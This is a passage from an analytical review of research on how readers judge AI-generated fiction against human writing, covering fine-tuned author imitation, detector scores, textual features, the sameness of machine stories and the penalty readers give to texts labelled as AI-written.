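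Copying from the authors' books does not seem to explain the imitations' success on style. About 10% of the words in the Ishiguro imitation were in phrases that also appear in his books, the highest share for any author. The researchers found no such phrases in the imitation of Ben Lerner, an American novelist and poet, yet its style win rate was the same 94%.

### AI detectors and clichés

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the passages through two AI detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and GPTZero flagged 91%. Pangram flagged one of the 30 fine-tuned passages, and GPTZero flagged none. Neither detector flagged any human passages at the threshold the researchers used.

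They then compared Pangram's scores with readers' choices. In the prompted pairs, trained readers had an estimated 69% chance of preferring a low-scoring passage for its quality and a 31% chance of preferring a high-scoring one. For general readers, the chances were 44% and 56%. After fine-tuning, trained readers no longer avoided high-scoring passages. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning removes the quirks that had put these readers off.

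The detector scores are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. In the prompted pairs, most machine passages scored close to 1 and most human passages close to 0, so a preference for low-scoring passages was almost the same as a preference for human ones. In the fine-tuned pairs, nearly all the passages had low scores, and we can learn little from such small variation. The estimated chance that a trained reader would prefer a high-scoring passage was 68%, but the 95% interval ran from 37% to 89%.

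The cliché analysis is more informative because it measures something in the text. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers separately marked those they considered real. They kept only the phrases both had marked and calculated the share of each passage's words that belonged to them. Passages with a higher share tended to have higher Pangram scores, with a correlation of 0.60.

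In the prompted pairs, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram scores and trained readers' choices. After fine-tuning, that fell to about 1%, which was not statistically different from zero. So clichés were part of what trained readers disliked, or at least were correlated with it. But all three textual features in the analysis together accounted for only about 25% of the link.

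### What the cost figures leave out

Fine-tuning a model on one author's books and generating 100,000 words, roughly a long novel, cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. At the rate paid in the trial, human writers would earn $25,000 for the same number of words, so the researchers put the saving at 99.7%. Most of the $81 pays for fine-tuning, which is done only once, so another 100,000 words from the same model would cost about $3.

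These figures cover only raw text and, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge, exclude the human work of planning a book, directing the model, joining the passages and editing the result. No passage in the trial was longer than 450 words. The $25,000 is the trial's pay rate scaled up to book length, but novelists are not usually paid by the passage. The comparison does show that the model's raw text is extremely cheap, which matters to the researchers' argument that fine-tuning a model to imitate an author should not count as fair use under US copyright law.

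### Was it a fair contest?

The human writers were imitating other authors, which is not how most of them would choose to write. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper based on the earlier group of readers, responds that imitation has long been part of learning to write. Many students on creative writing programmes imitate authors they admire, and the writers in the trial could choose their authors and take as long as they liked.

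This is a good defence of the style question, since readers were judging imitation, but a weaker defence of the quality question. Someone who writes well in their own voice may write less well when imitating Salman Rushdie, so the trial can't show that fine-tuned models beat these writers at their best. The pay may matter too. The writers earned $75 for 200 to 450 words, or 17 to 38 cents a word, which is reasonable for a short exercise but gives little reason to revise it for days.

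The fine-tuned models also had advantages over the writers. Each had trained on all or most of an author's books, while the writers had twenty excerpts and whatever they had already read. Chakrabarty and Dhillon calculate that fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as much text as the prompts. The models also trained on the same exercise they were tested on, and GPT-4o tidied up their passages before anyone judged them. The writers might also have done better if they had read everything by an author, practised the exercise hundreds of times and had a copy-editor.

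These advantages matter little for finding out what a publisher or an imitator could produce cheaply, because real users would have them too, but they matter more for comparing the abilities of people and machines.

Because they worked from summaries, the competitors also didn't have to invent what happens in a scene. In one task, the narrator of Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation* repeatedly watches footage of a woman who resembles a lost friend jumping from the World Trade Center. Most of what makes the scene disturbing is that idea, which the summary gave to every competitor. Chakrabarty and Dhillon rightly argue that the same content can become very different literature depending on how a writer words it, but the trial tested only the wording, not the ability to invent the content.

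Results from short passages may not hold for longer works. Mauk, in *A simple question about AI and art*, asks why nearly all attempts to demonstrate AI's literary ability use short excerpts and models trained to imitate particular professionals. Chakrabarty and colleagues answer that a short excerpt isolates the voice and quality that a writer has to sustain in a longer work, and that the models they used could not yet write a long narrative without help. Dhillon told UMSI that he is fairly confident the finding about style will hold for longer works, but he expects plot, pacing and consistency to be harder.

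All three models date from 2024. If newer models have a less clichéd default style, trained readers may no longer reject prompted text so firmly, and Claude's 43% suggests that the gap was already small for one model. There is less reason to think that a better model would do worse after fine-tuning, although its developer would have to let customers fine-tune it. At the time, GPT-4o was the only one of the three that customers could fine-tune through its developer's service.

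The 28 trained readers may also not represent experts in general. Most were aged 25 to 35, and all lived in the United States and had trained at similar programmes. Several have since won major fellowships or signed contracts with large publishers, so their judgement carries some weight in American literary publishing. Older critics or editors of genre fiction might have chosen differently.

### A novelist against a model of her own work

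Readers compared a machine's imitation of each of the 50 authors with a student's imitation, not with the author's own writing. The result therefore does not mean that anyone preferred the machine to Han Kang, for example. The introduction to Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, an interview with the novelists Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan, mistakenly describes graduate students as preferring AI imitations to "the writers themselves".

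Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the authors out because readers might recognise a published passage or find it online, and then favour it because it was the original. Unpublished work would avoid this problem, and Vara used some in a test she described in *The New Yorker* in 2025. She persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete with a model trained on all her published work. Working from descriptions, the model wrote its own versions of her passages, including some from a novel she had not yet published.

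Vara then showed the real and imitated passages to people who knew her writing. One of them, Mahajan, who teaches at Brown University and has read her work for about 20 years, could not reliably tell which passages were hers. Vara told Lit Hub that she was horrified and fascinated, particularly because she tries to do something new in each book and the model had still imitated one it had never seen.

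This test partly answers the objection about the original authors, but it measured recognition, not preference. Vara also picked passages she thought would be tricky, including a couple she thought could pass for AI, so her friends might have found a random selection from her novel easier to recognise.

Mahajan also suggested that style may matter more to authors than to readers, and imagined choosing a less distinctive book with a better plot over one in Vara's full voice. If so, an 80% win rate for style would be weak evidence of which book people would rather read. Vara replied that style can't be separated from a narrator's way of thinking or from the politics of a story, which would mean that a model that can reproduce a style has learned more than verbal habits.

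### What the writers thought afterwards

A few weeks after the trial, 21 of the 28 writers joined hour-long interviews, in which they learned that they had sometimes preferred the machine's passages. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. Some questioned their criteria, and some decided that the value of writing lies more in the process and intention behind it than in the quality of the text.

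In reacting this way, the writers may have been rationalising a result they disliked, in which case their blind choices are the better guide to their taste. Or they may have realised that their quick choice between two short passages didn't reflect everything they care about when they read. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, because the writers did not judge the passages again after learning who had written them.

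### Has anyone repeated the result?

Neither the *New York Times* quiz nor Vara's test closely replicates the work of Chakrabarty and colleagues, who describe both as independent support. The quiz used a prompted model and did not separate trained from general readers, and its readers only slightly preferred the machine's text. Vara's test relied on Chakrabarty's methods, and nobody in it chose which passage was better.

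A small trial from July 2026 provides similar evidence using a different method. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) describes an AI system that learns writing skills by trying to reconstruct existing fiction, then uses them to write scripts for short dramas. Five readers, two of them members of the research team, compared scripts blind. They preferred scripts written with the learned skills to those written without them in 49 of 75 judgements (65%). One of the readers, a professional screenwriter, also preferred the system's script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs.

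The screenwriter's result is too weak to count as a second reversal, because someone with no preference would have about a 30% chance of choosing the machine's script at least nine times out of 15. A convincing replication would need trained readers from outside the original group, several machine passages for each author, and human writers working in their own voices as well as in someone else's.

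## Which features of the texts explain readers' choices?

A text can win with one reader and lose with another because readers care about different things. Marco and colleagues built *The Reader is the Metric*, their reanalysis of earlier trials, on this idea. They describe a reader's liking for a text as a weighted sum:

$$U_j(x) = \sum_f w_{jf}\,x_f$$

Here $x_f$ is how much of feature *f* the text has, and $w_{jf}$ is how much reader *j* cares about it. Suppose a machine's story scores 8 for smoothness and 3 for surprise, and a person's story scores 5 and 7. A reader who gives smoothness 80% of the weight and surprise the rest scores the machine's story 7.0 and the person's 5.4, and picks the machine's. A reader who gives smoothness only 30% scores them 4.5 and 6.4, and picks the person's.

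### Five collections and 101 readers

To find out what real readers' weights look like, Marco and colleagues combined five public collections, with 1,471 texts in all.

| Collection | Machine / human texts | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses of about 80 words | 61 / 61 | 68 business students | Machine preferred in 58% of comparisons |
| Stories from online writing prompts | 960 / 96 | 10 online workers | Human stories rated higher on every measure |
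| A fight between Ignatius J. Reilly, a comic hero, and a pterodactyl | 60 / 5 | 10 creative writing students | Machine preferred in 23% |
| Synopses of imaginary films by Patricio Pron and GPT-4 | 120 / 60 | 6 literary experts | Machine preferred in 13% |
| *New Yorker* stories and machine versions of their plots | 36 / 12 | 7 critics and writers | Machine preferred in 2% |

These percentages partly reflect which models were tested. Twelve models wrote about the pterodactyl, and GPT-4's stories scored higher than the human ones on most qualities, so weaker models lowered the average. The online workers read stories by systems from the time of GPT-2.

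The researchers used software to measure 17 features of each text. Some are features of the sentences and vocabulary, such as sentence length and reading difficulty as calculated by a formula. Others include the range of themes, the variety of rhetorical devices, how positive the tone is and how much it changes, and how easily a language model could predict the next word.

They then built a separate model of each reader's preferences. They calculated how the texts in every pair that the reader had scored differently differed on each feature, and trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict which text had scored higher. The model gave an estimate of how much each feature mattered to that reader. Finally, they used a clustering program to sort the readers into two groups by these estimates alone, without information about the readers' training.

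Most of the business students and online workers fell into one group and most of the literary experts into the other. The creative writing students were split between the two. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered more in the first group. The experts' choices depended more on the range of themes, variation in sentence length, rhetorical devices and emotional tone.

The paper charts how well the models predicted each reader's choices between new pairs of texts, but doesn't give an average. The random forests did better than a simpler model that added up each feature's effect separately, which suggests that features matter in combination. For example, a reader might like long sentences in a comic monologue but not in a thriller.

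### Do the readers differ, or only the texts they read?

No collection had experts and general readers judge the same texts, so the two groups' preferences may differ only because they read different texts. The critics nearly always preferred Pron, whose sentences averaged about 35 words, to GPT-4, whose sentences averaged about 26. Sentence length would therefore help to predict the critics' choices even if none of them cared about it, and so would any other difference between Pron's texts and GPT-4's. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical models show associations, not causes.

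Some of the measurements for the shortest texts also look unreliable. The formula for reading difficulty counts long words and assumes a sample of about 30 sentences. An 80-word synopsis might have only three sentences, and then one three-syllable word raises the estimate from 3.1 to 6.4 years of education. The measure of vocabulary range divides the number of words by a count, so it can't be negative, yet its averages for these synopses are −646 for the human texts and −239 for the machine's. The conclusion that general readers like a rich vocabulary in readable prose relies heavily on this collection.

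The study of five-sentence stories by Ismayilzada and colleagues is better evidence that readers differ, because general readers and the two experts rated many of the same stories. The researchers tested which features predicted each group's creativity ratings. In the table, a positive number means that stories with more of a feature got higher ratings, with the other features held equal.

| Feature of the story | Experts | General readers |
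|---|---|---|
| Difference in meaning from other stories written for the same three words | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| Number of different words | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.37 |
| Novelty (unusual combinations of ideas) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| Surprise (changes from one sentence to the next) | 0.09 | −0.08 (not significant) |

Experts rated stories higher when they were unlike the others, while general readers rated them lower. This is close to what the weighted sum would predict, except that the same feature can attract some readers and put others off.

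However, the analysis didn't account for who wrote each story. Machine stories used more words and resembled one another more, and general readers preferred them, so any feature typical of machine stories would seem to please general readers. Repeating the analysis on the human stories alone would show whether the features themselves affect readers' preferences.

### Is machine writing easier to read?

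Deena Skolnick Weisberg suggested that ease of reading might explain why readers preferred ChatGPT's stories in her trial with Sydney Sears. In remarks quoted by Memnochian, a user of the forum Lemmy, she described AI writing as "clearer, more direct and easier to process". Themes were usually explicit in ChatGPT's stories, while readers had to infer them in the human stories. Weisberg's explanation is speculative because the trial did not vary the stories' clarity. Porter and Machery gave a similar explanation for their poetry result.

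Readers often find machine text easier to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, they judged the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs, and they tended to assume that a person had written whichever text they found easier. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) similarly found that authors made fewer edits to abstracts written by AI, mainly because of properties such as readability and not because of their beliefs about AI. Authors with doctorates did the opposite and edited the AI abstracts more, so experience seems to matter here as it does in fiction.

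Some machine text is hard to read. In LMU's *AI-generated news is harder to understand* (2024), more than 3,000 British readers each rated one of 24 news articles. They found the automated articles harder to understand, and criticised their choice of words and use of numbers. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that the models' stories had more complex sentences than the human ones and were potentially harder to read, but general readers still preferred them. The task asked for creative stories of at most five sentences, which may have encouraged the models to pack a lot into each one.

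A text can also have difficult sentences but an obvious meaning, as machine fiction often seems to. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with stories that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from the same premises. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written some of the stories, answered questions about each one, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its answers.

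| Feature | Machine stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Emotion shown mainly through the body | 81% | 38% |
| Emotion named directly | 8% | 29% |

The first two rows support Weisberg's description. The last two complicate it, because human writers were more likely to say outright that a character felt afraid, where a model would describe a tightening chest. Russell and colleagues did not ask readers which stories they preferred, so these figures show how the texts differ but not whether that affects readers' choices.

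Readability formulas can't settle the question either. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared people's judgements with 15 popular measures and five newer ones based on trained models. Four of the newer measures were consistently the most accurate, and the best traditional formula ranked about eighth on average. A text's topic and information also strongly affected how easy people found it, but formulas that count syllables and sentence lengths ignore both.

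### What happens when researchers change the text?

The obvious test of the ease-of-reading explanation would be to simplify a human story or complicate a machine one, keep the plot the same, and let readers choose blind. Rachel Son and colleagues came closest to this when they added metaphors and imagery to a ChatGPT story. The additions did not make readers more engaged, according to the Institute for Public Relations.

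That is weak evidence against the explanation, because the researchers changed only one story and the extra imagery may not have made it much harder to read. If the 260 readers were split evenly between the versions, the trial could easily have missed a difference of *d* = 0.2, which is larger than the preference in the *New York Times* quiz.

Two other experiments changed the texts, but neither tested ease of reading. In the contest with Pron, the experts rated GPT-4's synopses significantly higher when it wrote them for Pron's titles instead of its own, so a better starting idea improved the machine's text in their judgement. In the trial by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning kept the content the same and changed the prose, which made both groups of readers more likely to choose the machine's text. But it changed everything about the prose at once, and the analysis of clichés was an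 attempt to work out afterwards which changes had mattered.

### Does polish win quick comparisons?

Readers who judge quickly may also favour machine prose because it is polished. A reader notices a clumsy sentence immediately, but may need several pages to notice that a plot is predictable.

This is plausible because developers train models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and someone rating two answers is doing nearly the same task as a reader in a pairwise trial. We might therefore expect models trained this way to do well in such trials. Marco and colleagues cite research in which this kind of training reduced a measure of a model's originality by about 30%, so it may reward fluency at originality's expense.

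None of these trials tested the idea by giving some readers more time than others, or by asking the same readers to choose again after a second reading. In the trial by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers judged the same short passages and usually rejected the prompted ones, so a short text can't produce the preference on its own. The reader must also miss the faults that trained readers see, or not mind them.

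### Can an average hide opposite tastes?

General readers agree with one another very little, which has led some people to suspect that their average conceals strong but opposite preferences. It might, but low agreement can't show this. Say that 57% of choices go to the machine's text. Perhaps every reader picks it 57% of the time, more or less at random. Or perhaps 57% of readers always pick it and the other 43% never do. In both cases, two readers will make the same choice about a pair

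$$0.57^2 + 0.43^2 = 0.51$$

of the time. That is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 whether the readers are indifferent or bitterly divided.

Researchers need many choices from each reader to tell the two cases apart. Where they have collected them, some readers have shown opposite tastes. Two annotators in the trial by Wang and colleagues made nearly opposite choices between answers on Zhihu, and more than a quarter of Gorenz and Schwarz's raters disagreed with the majority and found people's jokes funnier than ChatGPT's.

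Readers' opposite tastes can explain why many results are close to 50%, but not why they so often lean towards text by language models. Something else, such as ease of reading or polish, must explain that.

### How alike are machine stories?

A reader in a trial usually sees only one or a few machine texts. Someone who regularly read machine fiction would see hundreds, and might notice repetition across them that a single comparison can't show.

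Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that help from generative AI made individual stories more creative but made the stories as a group more alike. Stories written entirely by models also tend to be alike, even when they come from different models. In the collection studied by Ismayilzada and colleagues, which included stories from 60 models, the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. For three of the four sets of prompt words, the human stories had about twice as many themes as the machine stories.

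Russell and colleagues found that the models' stories are also alike in plot and structure. By their measure of narrative choices, the two most different models were closer to each other than any model was to the human writers. Human stories also varied more. Their average distance from the typical human story was about a fifth greater than the average distance of a model's stories from that model's typical story.

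This comparison is somewhat unfair to each model, since the human stories came from anthologies with many authors. A single novelist's stories would also resemble one another, and many readers like that. But switching from one of these models to another would bring a reader much less variety than switching novelists.

Better prose doesn't remove this kind of sameness. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clichés, overwrought description and other typical faults in 278 stories it had written. Their software, which used only narrative choices, still identified the edited stories as machine-written almost as well as the originals, scoring 93.9 out of 100 compared with 95.5.

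Some of the sameness may come from the training a model receives after its initial training on text. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares continuations of the same story by a person, a model before this later training, and a model after it. In one example, a painter wakes after a painted room has seemed to cross into ordinary life. About 49% of the person's continuation was emotionally charged, compared with 42% of the earlier model's and 17% of the later one's. The later model had the painter sit up feeling "strangely refreshed", which is smooth and readable, and may be pleasant the first time a reader sees it.

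### How a winning story can make a losing shelf

Sameness could reverse a preference. Suppose a reader gives 7 out of 10 to whichever machine story they read first, then half a point less to each further one because it resembles the last. Human stories score 6 every time because they are all different. A reader new to machine stories would always choose the machine's story over the human one, but a reader who had already read three would give the next one 5.5 and choose the human story.

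| Stories read | Total enjoyment, machine shelf | Total enjoyment, human shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 18 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 47.5 | 60 |

The two shelves have equal totals at five stories, and beyond that the human shelf's total is higher. A mixed shelf of two machine stories and eight human ones would do better still, with a total of 61.5. Boredom is therefore a reason to include human stories, but not to avoid machine stories altogether.

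Readers with different tastes can also be better off with a varied set of stories, even if sameness doesn't bore them. Suppose five readers all give every machine story 7, while each of five human stories gets 9 from a different reader and 5 from the other four. A machine story then beats every human story by four votes to one, a win rate of 80%. But if the readers can browse, each can find a human story they rate 9, which is better than any machine story. They have to be able to find the right story, which reviews, covers and recommendations are partly meant to help with.

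### Do readers get tired of machine stories?

No published trial seems to have followed the same readers through many machine-written stories to see whether they like them less over time. The closest evidence is about recognition. In the contest with Pron, each expert read 120 synopses and gradually got better at telling which ones GPT-4 had written. Sears and Weisberg's readers were also better at spotting machine writing if they knew AI systems well. People can evidently learn a model's habits, but they may not come to dislike them. General readers in the trial by Chakrabarty and colleagues did not mark down passages that a detector could easily identify as machine-written.

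Some people want repetition. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved some form of fiction, and that a small number of heavy users requested much of it. Some of them, whom the essay calls "infinite story demanders", asked for variations on the same or similar stories over long periods. But these users had chosen the story themselves, and readers who find much the same plot in several unrelated books may be less pleased.

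## What happens when readers are told who wrote the text?

Readers rate a text lower when they believe a language model wrote it, even if the words are identical. The drop is small on average, but language models also have only a small lead in most blind trials of short fiction, so a truthful label could cancel that lead. It is less clear that labels change what readers do, because the main experiments that measured payment, reading time or changes of opinion found no significant overall effect.

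### Sixteen experiments on the disclosure penalty

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. Each participant read and rated a poem or a short piece of prose, usually written by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the text and others that a person had. They usually described this person only as a participant in an earlier study, so the human label didn't suggest fame or skill.

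Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, gives an effect size of *d* = 0.24 and says the effect was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. By the formula used for short fiction, a reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a reader who saw the AI label about 57% of the time, so many readers who think an AI wrote a text still like it more than other readers who think a person did.

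In their last experiment, Raj and colleagues showed each of 1,572 readers one of five human-written stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition. The AI label lowered the stories' ratings by 0.393 points, and a label crediting a person who had used an AI model lowered them by 0.390. Since people wrote all five stories, poor machine writing doesn't explain the penalty.

Readers penalised AI assistance as heavily as AI authorship. An experiment with ChatGPT's texts had a similar result. But the label didn't specify how much the AI had contributed, and some readers may have assumed that it wrote most of the text. A label such as "The author used AI to check the spelling" might lead to a much smaller penalty.

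### Attempts to reduce the penalty

Raj and colleagues tried to eliminate the penalty in most of the 16 experiments, but nothing they tried reliably reduced it. They varied the texts, comparing poems with prose, first-person with third-person narration, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality. They also showed readers articles about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities, and gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture.

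In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but this difference did not appear in a follow-up with new stories. In another, giving the AI human traits made the penalty worse, but two repeats showed no such effect. A few chance results are likely when researchers test so many changes. Without the repeats, either result could have been published as evidence of how to soften the penalty.

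The penalty was also stable from March 2023 to June 2024, while the models improved a lot. Those data are now more than two years old, and far more people use AI. Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that AI is a moving target and that the finding holds "at least at this point".

### Is lost authenticity the reason?

Raj and colleagues think readers penalise AI writing because it seems less authentic. In eight of the experiments in *The authenticity penalty*, readers rated the text's authenticity as well as its appeal. The label lowered appeal by 0.327 in total. A statistical analysis attributed 0.292 of this, or 89%, to lower authenticity. The remaining 0.034 was not significantly different from zero.

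This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the label must have caused the drop in both ratings, but they did not assign authenticity at random. Because of the halo effect, a reader who is put off by the label for some other reason may also rate the text as less authentic. In some of the experiments, ratings of the author's effort or understanding of human feelings explained the penalty about as well. Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity because it explained the penalty in every experiment that measured it. A better test would change authenticity directly, for example by telling some readers that the AI had based its story on a real person's diary.

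The main rival explanation is that readers enjoy a story more when they think its author put more effort into it. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 readers one of two stories of about 200 words, both by Claude, and asked how long the author had spent on it. Typical estimates were 148 minutes when the label named a human writer, 75 minutes with no label, and 6 minutes when it named Claude. Readers who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, including those who knew that it was Claude's (a correlation of 0.37).

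On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were not significant. If perceived effort strongly affected ratings, a more than twentyfold difference in estimated time should have had a bigger effect.

Todasco and Cesare conclude that any penalty in their setting is probably small, which is compatible with the 16 larger experiments. The gap between their AI and human labels is a *d* of about 0.14, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45, which includes 0.24. The average may also hide differences between readers. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it was attributed to Claude, while people with a high opinion were little or no less willing. Of the original 300 participants, 14% couldn't correctly recall the author information, although they had seen it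 just before the story.

### The same passages under true and false labels

In *The human-authorship halo*, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin of Princeton University asked 556 people whether Queneau's passage or GPT-4's better matched a named style, such as science fiction or Cockney. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and the third saw swapped labels, so that GPT-4's passage carried Queneau's name. Thirteen language models then did the same task.

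| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | AI judges choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passages slightly more often than Queneau's. That lead disappeared when the passages were labeled correctly and more than doubled when the labels were swapped. People chose GPT-4's passages 13.7 percentage points more often with swapped labels than with correct ones.

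One label named a celebrated author and the other a piece of software, so some readers may have favoured Queneau's reputation rather than human writing in general. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", only on the AI judges, whose bias stayed about the same. The question was also about style, not about which passage readers enjoyed more.

The AI judges' bias was 34.3 points, about two and a half times as large as people's, and all 13 models were more biased than the average person. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by each of the 14, and the bias was 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn a bias against machine art from the human writing and ratings used in their training, though they did not test this.

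One exercise called for a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case *e*. GPT-4's attempt contained nine *e*s, while the translation of Queneau's had none. AI judges chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time under true labels and 64% when told a person had written it. Human judges chose it less often under the false label (18%, down from 39%), but each group had only about 30 people, so that drop could be chance.

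The judges' written reasons changed too. One model praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction passage when the labels were true, but called them excessive when the labels were swapped. Many researchers now use language models to grade writing. If those models are told who wrote each text, their verdicts will be a poor guide to what human readers think.

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, also swapped labels on stories that researchers had written for persuasion studies and on GPT-4's versions of them. Across three experiments, the AI label consistently made readers less absorbed in a story and more inclined to argue with it in their heads, whether a person or GPT-4 had written it.

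Who actually wrote the story had a less consistent effect than the label. Chu and Liu report in their abstract that GPT-4's stories were less absorbing than the human ones in one experiment and about equally absorbing in the other two. In two of the three experiments, readers also mentally argued less with GPT-4's stories. The label worked against this advantage, which was the only one GPT-4's stories had.

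### Where the label matters less

The penalty for an AI label is smaller for factual writing, and sometimes absent. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared 383 readers who saw an AI label with 391 who saw no source. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust, interest, understanding or willingness to share the text. The largest difference was in trust (*d* = 0.14).

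In one trial, disclosing AI authorship may have improved readers' ratings. *Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) tested blog posts about food research on 366 mostly highly educated people in 11 countries. Readers rated ChatGPT's posts slightly lower than the researchers' own, but not when a statement disclosed that AI had written them. Both results are weak, since chance alone could produce each of them up to 10% of the time. The disclosure also included the researchers' assurance that they had checked the post and took full responsibility for it, which may have reassured readers more than the mention of AI worried them.

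Disclosing AI help seems to hurt personal messages most. Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people to judge the writers of six kinds of text before and after learning that AI had helped. Disclosure generally made the writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, and the largest falls were in social and interpersonal writing. Participants complained of lost sincerity and effort. The falls were smaller among people who knew more about AI, whereas Raj and colleagues found that familiarity with AI tools made no consistent difference.

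The penalty for text labeled as written by a language model plausibly depends on how much the reader cares about the author. An apology is valuable partly because someone meant it, while instructions for storing grain are useful whoever wrote them. Fiction and poetry probably fall in between. No experiment has compared all these kinds of writing with the same readers and labels, so this is a guess.

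### Will readers pay less for an AI's story?

The main evidence on payment comes from an experiment by Abel and Johnson. Labeling a story as AI-written lowered readers' ratings of it but not how much they would give up to finish it.

All participants read a short biography of the acclaimed author Jason Brown, then the first part of a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written the story in Brown's style, but participants who saw no AI label believed Brown had written it. The researchers then asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing, from zero to six, they would do for it.

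The method gave participants a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a participant offers up to 20 cents to read the ending, and a computer then picks a price at random. If the price is 12 cents, the participant pays 12 cents and reads the ending. If it is 30 cents, the participant keeps the whole bonus and doesn't read it. The offer affects whether the participant buys the ending but not the price. A participant who offers too much may pay more than the ending is worth to them, and one who offers too little may miss the ending at a price they would have accepted.

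| Measure | Story credited to Brown | Difference when readers knew it was ChatGPT's | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money offered | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents | −2.8 to +2.3 |
| Work offered | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 minutes | −0.29 to +0.21 |
| Time spent on the first part | 162 seconds | −4 seconds | −17 to +9 |

Readers who knew that ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. Although 37% of readers said they would pay more for human writing, those in this group who saw the AI label offered about as much for the story as those who didn't, despite rating it about half a standard deviation lower.

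This result rules out a large effect on payment but not a modest one. The interval for payment includes a fall of 2.8 cents, which is 15% of the average offer, and a 15% fall in what readers would pay for a book would matter to its publisher.

It can't even show that payment fell by less than the ratings would predict. Among all the participants, people who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If that relationship holds for changes caused by the label, a fall of 0.28 in ratings should reduce the average offer by

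$$0.28 \times 4.8 \approx 1.3 \text{ cents, or about 7\%.}$$

A fall of that size is well inside the interval, but with 654 participants the experiment had only about an 18% chance of detecting it. It would have needed nearly 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance. So the evidence is consistent with readers ignoring the label when they pay, or with readers paying slightly less because they like the story slightly less.

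The timing also matters, because participants had already read half the story and wanted to know how it ended. Someone choosing a book in a shop hasn't started it, and may put it back as soon as they see the label. Abel and Johnson partly address this by measuring reading time. Their participants knew who the author was before they began, but couldn't choose a different story.

Raj and colleagues also gave 864 participants in one experiment the chance to give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text by the same author, and the label did not significantly affect whether they did. This is the second payment test to point in the same direction, and both involved very small sums.

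### Does a label weaken an argument?

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labeling the author of a persuasive message affects how far readers change their minds. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by a language model about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

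The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, but the 95% interval runs from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. The AI label changed the shift by 0.11 points compared with no label. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. Participants judged the messages about equally accurate and were about equally willing to share them regardless of label.

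This null result is more informative than the one for payment because Gallegos and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a three-point difference. Even so, the interval is consistent with the AI label reducing the persuasive effect by up to 30% compared with a human expert label, or 18% compared with no label. Among people who believed the label they saw, the gap was slightly larger, at 1.82 points, but not quite statistically significant. Older participants' views shifted about three points less under the AI label than under the human one.

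The design favoured a small effect because the label described the AI as an expert and the researchers chose policies about which few people had strong views. Labels might matter more for a message about abortion from an AI with no stated expertise.

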